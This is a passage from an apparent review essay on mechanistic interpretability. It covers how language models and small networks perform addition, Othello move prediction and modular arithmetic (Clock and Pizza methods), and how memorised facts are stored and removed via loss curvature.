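The rules look more organised in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how the model computes 36 + 59. One path estimates the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the exact last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

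Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path's estimate only needs to be within 5 of the true sum. The estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, and the model answers 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how Claude computed the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths. Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but it learned to add by getting better at predicting numbers, and nothing in training forces its explanation to match the method it uses.

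The feature for 6 and 9 is a memorised entry in a table of single digits, but it is also active in unexpected contexts. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number added to 1959, the year before the journal began, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that handles 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

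The model therefore reuses a memorised fact in different calculations. A complete table of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries, whereas a table for last digits needs only 100. The researchers warn that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are ones where it worked.

### A network that plays Othello

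The case for memorised rules draws on Othello as well as arithmetic. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data never included the board itself, but probes can read the state of each square from its activations. Editing those activations changes which moves the model predicts are legal.

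In 2024, researchers examined how the network computes the state of the squares and found many local rules, rather than the compact board-tracking algorithm that the earlier evidence seems to strongly support. One neuron responds when a disc has just been placed on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule to other parts of the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it.

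The network recognises legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the layers recognised about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Each of these neurons recognised patterns that make one particular move legal. Ablating a neuron typically changed the probability of its move far more than that of any other.

A short computer program could apply the rules of Othello without error, but the network's top prediction is an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. Still, the researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a short algorithm.

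Many partly reliable rules working in parallel may be close to the best that the network's design allows. A person updates the board after each move, but the network can't work through a whole game this way, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Its early layers also can't use the board it worked out for the previous position, because that result exists only in the later layers. The network therefore has to work out the whole board again from the list of moves each time.

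Another game-playing network gave a different result. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on those representations. This is evidence against the idea that networks can learn only rules of thumb, though Leela may still use them in other positions.

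### A general method for the same task

The most direct counterexample comes from arithmetic itself. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found rules. They concluded that all three use a general method called the Clock, which other researchers first found in small networks trained on modular addition.

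In this account, a model represents a number a by its position along a line and on four circles. A circle with period T represents a by two coordinates:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The other circles work the same way, and together they identify the sum. The line and the circles form a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

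To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, researchers changed the first number in a problem and then restored its original activation. This raised the original answer's score by 8.34. Restoring only the helix, which has nine coordinates, raised it by 7.21, while restoring the best nine directions from a standard statistical method raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that method on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably leaves out something those tasks use.

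Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. MLP layers 14 to 18 mostly take in the helices for the two numbers and build one for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into the answer. They couldn't isolate how the network combines the helices, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods, and it seemed to have less influence in Llama than in the other models.

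The two stages suggest another interpretation of the rules. A neuron that fires when the result is between 150 and 180 needs some information about the result as input. Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found concern the result, and some of their examples come from the last few layers, long after a probe can read the answer. These neurons may be converting a sum that the network has already computed into a word. Ablating them would damage exactly the matching problems under either interpretation, so the ablations don't show which is correct.

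### Twenty-eight neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) helps reconcile the accounts. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, whereas the researchers had expected it to go round a circle of twelve months. It uses the same neurons for ordinary addition, months, weekdays and hours.

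The team identified 28 of these neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle.

One of these neurons fires when an even and an odd number are added, giving an odd sum. On its own, it looks like a heuristic, because this is a remainder rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues described. Its partner fires for even sums. The pair helps because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but 180 degrees apart on the circle with period 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the large circles alone are too imprecise to separate 17 from 16 and 18. When Feucht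 and colleagues ablated only this pair, the model's predictions shifted towards the numbers next to the right answer.

So neurons that individually act as narrow rules can together form a general method. This account has gaps too. The team had to make the circles ten times their normal size to change the model's answers by moving its position on them, which suggests that later layers also draw on something else.

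### When rules add up to an algorithm

Critics of the bag-of-heuristics view argue that a network made of narrow rules could still be running an algorithm. A computer chip adds numbers with logic gates, each of which applies a trivial rule to a couple of bits. Many gates work at the same time, and the procedure is in how they are arranged, so an observer who examined them one by one would see only a mass of local checks. Transformers also do much of their work in parallel, so even a perfect algorithm inside one might look like a bag of rules.

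The critics propose a better way to distinguish algorithms from heuristics, borrowed from the theory of circuits. A set of rules counts as an algorithm if a short description could generate all of them, for inputs of any size. For example, "Do the same for every pair of digits, and pass on the carry" generates an adder of any length. A heuristic is a rule that no such description covers. Othello-GPT's rule for A4 would be part of an algorithm if the network had equivalent rules for every square and direction. If it learned only some of them, the shortest accurate description would have to list the ones it learned.

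This also answers a common complaint that the heuristics view can't be proved wrong. A supporter of the view has conceded that any computation, including a textbook algorithm, can be broken into small rules if enough of them are allowed. The claim is testable only when someone specifies how many rules are needed.

The existing accounts of addition differ greatly in length.

| Account | What someone would have to list | What it leaves unexplained |
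|---|---|---|
| Plain memorisation | 10,000 answers for numbers up to 99 | How the model handles any other sum |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 3,200 neurons and their rules | How neurons that depend on the result obtain it |
| Lindsey and colleagues | A table of 100 digit pairs, plus rules for rough size | Whatever the substitute features miss |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | A formula with one line and four circles | How the layers combine the numbers |

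The shortest account is right only if it also matches what the network does. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formula, those neurons kept about 75% of their performance. The lost quarter could come from noise in the fit or from rules that the formula doesn't cover. The fairest way to decide between the two accounts would be to write both out in full and compare their lengths at the same accuracy, which nobody has done yet.

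### Unfamiliar inputs

Testing a model on new inputs can also help separate the two readings, since an algorithm should keep working on inputs that memorised rules don't cover. The original arithmetic studies are a poor test of this because they only used numbers that the model reads as a single token. With both numbers between 0 and 300, there are only about 90,000 possible additions, and a large enough set of rules could cover them all.

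*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the months task, using questions where the month's number plus the number of months to add could reach 96. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy over the whole set was only 36.3%. An exact procedure would divide by 12 and keep the remainder, however large the sum.

The model's errors on months questions seem to arise mainly after the addition. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant activations from questions the model had answered wrongly into ordinary addition problems, it produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", it had often reached 30 but failed to convert 30 into June. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general way to add but an unreliable way to convert the result, so whether it uses an algorithm may depend on the step of the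 calculation.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran a milder test in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Some neurons were important in all three formats and mostly followed the same types of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, these neurons are in the layers where the answer becomes readable, so copying their activations may simply have copied the answer. The overlap between formats is better evidence that the rules aren't tied to one way of writing a calculation.

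Other results favour narrower rules. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* found that Gemma-2-2b, a small model, uses substantially different methods for closely related kinds of arithmetic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) made a more direct comparison. It specified the correct rule for comparing quantities and several heuristics before any model's internals were examined, then tested which best predicted the models' behaviour, including when researchers altered their activations. A heuristic that uses only the numbers, for example, would rank 500 metres as longer than 3 kilometres. The paper concluded that models rely on separate heuristics for the number and the unit. Specifying the candidates first avoids the temptation to find a rule for every neuron, but the test can only choose among the explanations that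 were included.

These 2026 arithmetic tests used the Llama 3 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which date from 2024, and GPT-J and Pythia, which are older. Larger models might have learned more complete procedures, or just more rules. A model that writes out its working can also follow the schoolbook method one digit at a time, even if it finds each digit from a memorised table. The nearest evidence from a newer model is the "ends in 91" features in Claude Opus 4.6, which resemble Haiku's last-digit path, though the researchers didn't trace the calculation behind them.

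## What a fully solved example shows about the right level

Nobody has fully explained a large language model, so nobody can check which level a full explanation would use. Researchers have come much closer with small networks trained on a single mathematical task. The most studied task is modular addition, written (a + b) mod p. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 6 + 8 gives 2.

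Each view of the right level predicts something different about such a network. If the algorithm is in the weights, someone should be able to work out from them what the network does on every input, without running it. If neurons are the right units, each should have one describable function, and together these functions should make up the procedure. If learned patterns matter most, a few concepts should explain the network, and the same explanation should fit other networks with quite different weights. If networks mostly consist of memorised rules, there should be no short explanation, and the network should fail on many sums that weren't in its training data.

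### The Clock method

The Clock method, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also reported in language models, places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. With p = 7, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. The sum is 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9, which is the position of 2. This is the right answer because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

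The network represents each angle x by the coordinates cos x and sin x, and two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 6 are (0.62, −0.78). Putting them into the identities gives (−0.22, 0.97), the coordinates of 2. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies the matching coordinates of c and the sum, then adds the two products. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

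One circle gives the right answer the highest score, but only just when p is large. With p = 113, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. The method therefore uses several circles, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next covers k times the basic angle, so numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another. The total score is

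score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where 2π is a full turn. For a = 3, b = 6 and p = 7, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the same wrong answers score 0.40. If k = 3 were added, the right answer would score 3 and every wrong answer would score −0.5.

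### The Clock in a trained network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the discovery of this method in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Nobody had designed the network to work this way. The researchers trained it on addition mod 113, using only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

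The team first looked for waves in the weights using the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The table that turns each input number into a vector had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of a cosine and a sine wave at each of these five frequencies, giving ten directions in all.

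The activations along each of the ten directions also closely followed the cosine or sine of the summed angle, which explained 93 to 98% of their variance. The score formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

A formula can fit well without describing what the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than random guessing. So the part of the network that the formula leaves out seems to be mostly noise rather than a second method the team had missed.

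### The Pizza method

The Clock method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this, but a layer of ReLU neurons has no direct way to multiply two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers with fixed attention, which always blended the two numbers in the same proportions. These networks also learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they used a different method.

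The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 3 and 6 with k = 1, this is (−0.14, −0.17), at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, the same angle as in the Clock method. For some pairs the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, so its angle differs by 180 degrees. Doubling turns that difference into a full turn, so the answer stays the same. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices, which is why the method is called Pizza.

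Doubling an angle is easier than multiplying for a ReLU network, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The trained networks use a more elaborate version of this method.

The weakness of the method is that the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums differ. The score on each circle is therefore the Clock score multiplied by an extra factor:

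|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 3 and 6, the factor is only 0.22 when k = 1, which cuts the right answer's lead over its nearest rivals from 0.38 to 0.08. When k = 2, the factor is 0.90, because the two numbers aren't nearly opposite on that circle. With both circles, the right answer scores 1.12 and the best wrong answer 0.36.

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. In a network with fixed attention, they kept one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer 33% of the time, while the three main circles together reached 91%. The network was running several imperfect copies of the same method and adding up the results.

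The method a network learned depended on settings unrelated to the task. The team varied how much of the normal, learned attention each network kept. Networks that kept little learned the Pizza method and networks that kept a lot learned the Clock method, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock method. Some networks in between may have used one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

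Most of the networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments placed the numbers on circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The team left these networks' methods for later work, so modular addition is solved for only some of the networks that learn it.

### How the neurons double an angle

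Even for the circular networks, the early explanations described what enters the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every possible input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out the doubling from the weights of Pizza networks.

Each neuron fires most strongly when the midpoint lies at the neuron's preferred angle, φ, and it raises the scores of answers near the angle 2φ. The preferred angles are spread evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. The exact area is two-thirds of the Clock score, and with enough neurons the sum comes close to it. This let Yip and colleagues put a limit on the layer's error for all inputs without testing each one. Supporters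 of reading the weights hope for this kind of guarantee, but the team knew what to look for because others had already found the circles.

The description of a single neuron gives little hint that the network can add. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of simpler two-layer networks, splits each neuron's contribution into the correct signal and two unwanted terms, one of them twice as large as the signal. Most of the unwanted part cancels when the contributions of neurons with different preferred angles are added. Each neuron still has one describable job, as the neuron view predicts, since it follows a wave of a single frequency.

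The same team trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions, without retraining. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value or the square, but its accuracy fell to 4% with the cube, about what guessing gives for p = 23. The procedure needs a function that treats positive and negative inputs alike to some degree, but the exact function hardly matters. This is good evidence for describing the procedure at a higher level than the network's arithmetic.

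The frequencies can also differ between networks trained on identical data because, in the team's analysis, the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that networks learn waves because of a regularity in the data. Adding 1 to either number moves the answer along by 1, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts.

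### A more abstract procedure

If small changes in settings lead networks to learn different methods, an explanation of one network might be of little use for understanding another. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these methods are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

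The exact theorem splits a large problem into small ones. Suppose we want to find a number from 0 to 90. There are 91 possibilities, and 91 is 7 × 13. If the number leaves a remainder of 3 when we divide it by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when we divide it by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

A prime number such as 7 can't be split into smaller factors, but the circles narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table of scores for 3 + 6, the circle with k = 1 gives positive scores only to 1, 2 and 3, and the circle with k = 2 only to 2, 5 and 6, so 2 is the only number in both groups. Each group's members are close together on one of the circles. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, after the exact groups (cosets) in the theorem.

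They found the pattern in networks with and without attention, with one to four layers, and for both prime and non-prime p. The theory also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and the counts in trained networks followed that curve closely. For p = 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

The shared procedure explains why networks with different frequencies and different kinds of attention can all succeed. It explains much less about any particular network, because it requires only that each frequency pick out a group containing the answer and doesn't specify how the network finds that group. Someone who knew only this procedure couldn't predict that a Pizza network has trouble with nearly opposite numbers. The procedure also doesn't determine how many neurons each frequency needs, or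 explain why one-layer networks with fixed input vectors learn every possible frequency while those that learn their input vectors use only a handful.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on related tasks, such as combining two reorderings of a list. They rely partly on earlier research that found exact cosets in such networks. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the earlier explanation guarantees correct answers only under extra conditions, which the earlier researchers hadn't explicitly checked.

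An overlapping team has since questioned whether the Clock and Pizza methods were ever separate. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each type. The inputs to the neurons formed nearly the same disc whether attention was fixed or learned, as the Pizza method predicts. Even Zhong and colleagues' published example of the Clock method had this disc. The new paper concludes that the pure Clock method "does not occur naturally in practice". That may be too strong, because one of Zhong and colleagues' measures still tends to give different values for the two types of network, though it doesn't always distinguish them. Nearly three years after the first explanation, researchers were still arguing about which method these networks use.

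### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether enough testing would rule out all but one explanation. They used a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Several simple procedures compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. An explanation has to specify a procedure and where in the network each step happens. The researchers applied three standard tests and counted the explanations that passed with a perfect score.

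| Test | What passed |
|---|---|
| Part of the network computes XOR after everything else is gone | 85 circuits |
| Every neuron in such a circuit can stand for a logical step, consistently from layer to layer | 45,543 interpretations, about 536 per circuit |
| Changing the activations that stand for a step changes the output as a proposed procedure predicts | 159 ways to locate two procedures in the network |

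The team tried only two procedures in the last test, and both passed. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which interpretation was right either.

The tests were easier to pass than those for modular addition. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A circuit also passed the first test if it could do the job alone, whether or not the full network relied on it. The adversarial test that exposed the six-part circuit for "her" in Goodfire's language model would probably eliminate some of the 85. The evidence for the Clock method, which came from thousands of inputs and from the weights,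 is far stronger. Still, even though the Clock method passed every test its discoverers set, other researchers later described the same kind of network differently.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having many explanations may not matter if all of them predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. It matters more to someone who plans to edit the network, because two explanations that place a step in different neurons imply different edits.

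### What this means for the dispute

Modular addition counts against the strongest form of the heuristics view. The network handled thousands of sums it had never seen, and a one-line formula describes how it did so. Each circle acts like a rule of thumb that narrows the answer to a few candidates, but the same formula generates all these rules. Together they therefore qualify as an algorithm under the standard that critics of the heuristics view proposed.

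Among the other views, the example best supports starting with learned patterns. Finding the circles made the rest of the network interpretable, including the neurons and weights. But Clock and Pizza networks have the same circles, so knowing which patterns a network represents isn't enough to tell how it uses them. Researchers had to study the neurons and weights to learn that and to establish the guarantee about all inputs. The most abstract description fits the most networks but is the least useful for making predictions about any one of them. This suggests that the right level depends on the question, and that a claim at one level needs checking at another.

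There is good reason to doubt that the same success will carry over to language. Researchers knew the exact rule the network had to learn, could list every possible input, and had a mathematical tool that suited the task. Without the right tool, even an orderly network can look disordered. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this apparent disorder came from using the Fourier transform for addition. A transform suited to multiplication revealed that the network was adding exponents, using the same method as the Clock algorithm. For example, mod 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Some language model behaviour that now looks like a bag of heuristics could turn out to be equally orderly, but nobody knows which mathematics would reveal it, or whether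 any would.

Nanda and colleagues also point out that their network solved one task with one circuit, and that analysing it still took a lot of manual work. Larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Circles also appear when language models add numbers, but they explain only part of that calculation.

Language also differs from modular addition in how much a model has to memorise. The small network first memorised its training pairs, and the general circuit formed gradually while it still held them. Training penalised large weights throughout, and once the circuit had formed, this penalty removed the memorised answers, which were no longer needed. No formula gives a country's capital from its name, so a language model has to keep a great many facts of this kind memorised.

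## Whether stored facts and general procedures can be separated in the weights

If a model keeps its memorised facts in some weights and its general procedures in others, researchers could treat the first group as a database, where it is enough to know the contents, and look for algorithms only in the second. If the same weights hold both, any account of a procedure will be mixed up with thousands of unrelated facts.

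Many abilities are hard to classify as either stored facts or general procedures. A model that recites a page word for word has memorised it. A model also has to memorise that Paris is the capital of France, but it can use that fact in sentences it has never seen. Arithmetic may combine general steps with memorised single-digit sums.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In the series *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. The team used ablations to isolate five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that map an athlete's name to a sport. The team couldn't work out how these layers do this, and came to think that pure lookup has no ordinary circuit to find.

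A task is pure memorisation when no general property of the inputs predicts the answer. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. The intermediate steps of a circuit normally represent useful general properties, such as the windows and wheels in the car circuit. A network that only looks up facts has no such properties to use. It may still represent that an athlete's first name is George, but this doesn't determine the athlete's sport.

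Each neuron can be described exactly as a lookup table, but together these tables are longer than a list of athletes and their sports, and they explain no more than the list does. One neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on through all 1,500 names. The network adds up the tables, and training has set the entries so that the right sport usually gets the highest total.

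Few real tasks are pure memorisation. A model can form English plurals by adding an "s" and memorising exceptions such as "children". Even the sports task has some regularities, since a probe given only the last token of a name can predict the sport better than chance. The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". A circuit could explain the rules of thumb, and only the exceptions would need a lookup.

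### More facts than neurons

The argument is compatible with neurons that have a clear meaning, because it applies only to what the network can use before it has found the answer. A neuron that adds "basketball" to the residual stream can be understood from its output, even if only a list of names explains when it fires. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that the many neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

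Some knowledge may depend on much less of the network. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond consistently to varied prompts about one person or thing. Suppressing one of these "entity cells" could prevent the model from recalling facts about that entity in particular. The evidence was weaker in six other models. An entity cell also might not store the facts, but only help the model recognise which entity the prompt is about.

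Linsefors argues that superposition isn't a very useful concept in practice. One objection is that language models store more facts than they have neurons, which looks like a strong argument that neurons are in superposition. She isn't persuaded, and her position is at least possible in principle because neurons can work in combination, just as 20 yes-or-no properties are enough to tell a million people apart.

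The number of neurons is also a poor measure of how much a network can store, because each neuron has thousands of weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, built MLPs that store facts by formula, without any training. Each fact links a key vector k, such as the one for France, to a value vector v, such as the one for Paris. Random input weights turn a key into a list of neuron activations, φ(k). For F facts, the matrix of output weights is

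B = (1/F) × (v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + …)

Given a key, the MLP returns a weighted sum of all the stored values, where each value's weight is the similarity between its key's activations and the given key's. Suppose France's activations have a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.1 with Japan's and −0.1 with Italy's. Leaving out the factor 1/F, the output for France is Paris + 0.1 Tokyo − 0.1 Rome, which is closest to Paris.

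Picking one answer out of F takes about log₂F bits, so storing F facts takes on the order of F log F weights, and the construction achieves this rate. A million facts take about 20 bits each, or 20 million bits in total. Up to a constant factor, 20 million weights make up only a few thousand neurons in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Trained MLPs are 6 to 10 times more efficient than the construction.

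In this network, each fact has its own rank-one part of the weights, and an engineer who knows the fact's key and value can delete the fact by subtracting that part. Someone who had only the finished matrix couldn't do this, because the matrix contains more facts than it has rows or columns, and all the facts share the same neurons.

Garcia and colleagues leave open whether trained language models store facts this way. The neurons in their construction have random input weights and mix all the keys together, so it shows that there is enough room for the facts but doesn't support Linsefors's view of neurons. *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* gives some evidence against her view. It describes a small network, trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, that partly used a mechanism designed to compute in superposition.

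### Curvature, for one text and for many

Separating facts from procedures may be easier than separating facts from one another. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate facts from procedures in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring how sensitive a model's loss is to small changes in its weights. A direction in weight space has high curvature if the loss rises steeply when the weights move either way along it, and is flat if the loss barely changes.

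For a single memorised text, some directions have very high curvature, because a slight change to the weights along them can stop the model from reciting the text. Averaging over many texts makes these directions look flatter than directions that many texts share. Suppose one direction matters to all of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for each, and another matters only to one memorised text, with a curvature of 100. The first has an average curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1.

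Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical because the curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. The team therefore approximated it with K-FAC, which uses two measurements for each weight matrix: how the incoming activations vary, and how sensitive the loss is to the matrix's outputs. Each measurement gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a size. Pairing an input direction with an output direction gives a rank-one part of the weight matrix, the same form as a VPD subcomponent. The part's estimated curvature is the product of the two directions' sizes.

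The edit kept the parts of the model with the highest curvature until they made up at least 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. For example, multiplying input sizes of 6 and 4 by output sizes of 3 and 1 gives four parts with curvatures of 18, 12, 6 and 4, for a total of 40. The first two make up 75% of that, so the edit keeps them and removes the others.

The team applied this to MLP layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model with public training data. They used memorised passages to choose the layers, but K-FAC itself needed no labels showing which texts the model had memorised.

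Measurements before the edit showed that the separation was only partial. At layer 22, memorised text and other text both activated the flattest half of the input directions and the most curved tenth, but to different degrees. The flattest half responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### What the edit removed

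To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the original and edited models 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether each produced the next 48 exactly. The original model did this for 99.9% of the chosen passages and the edited model for 3.4%. On famous quotations, which were not used to choose the layers, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, trained to forget specific passages, reduced the rate on these quotations to 60%.

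The edit worked even better on an image classifier that the team had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave 3.5% of these images their random label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The general procedure could evidently classify most of the mislabelled images correctly once the memorised labels were removed.

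In the language model, the results for other abilities fell between these extremes.

| Ability | Share of original accuracy left after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, which is surprising because arithmetic has exact general procedures. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its score on mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

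Logical reasoning scores held up well, but the team's example of an improvement is less convincing. Asked to evaluate "False or not True and False", the original model answered "True" and the edited model correctly answered "False". Both wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as true. The edited model then also grouped the expression incorrectly, which happened to produce the right answer.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the loss by about 6%. Curvature may not be essential to the effect on recitation, because a simpler edit did almost as well on the 7B model. This edit ignores the data and removes the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect. It cut recitation to 3.0% for documents and 17.5% for quotations. But the curvature method was clearly better at reducing recitation of quotations in a smaller language model and at recovering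 true labels in the image classifier.

### Rare facts and rare procedures

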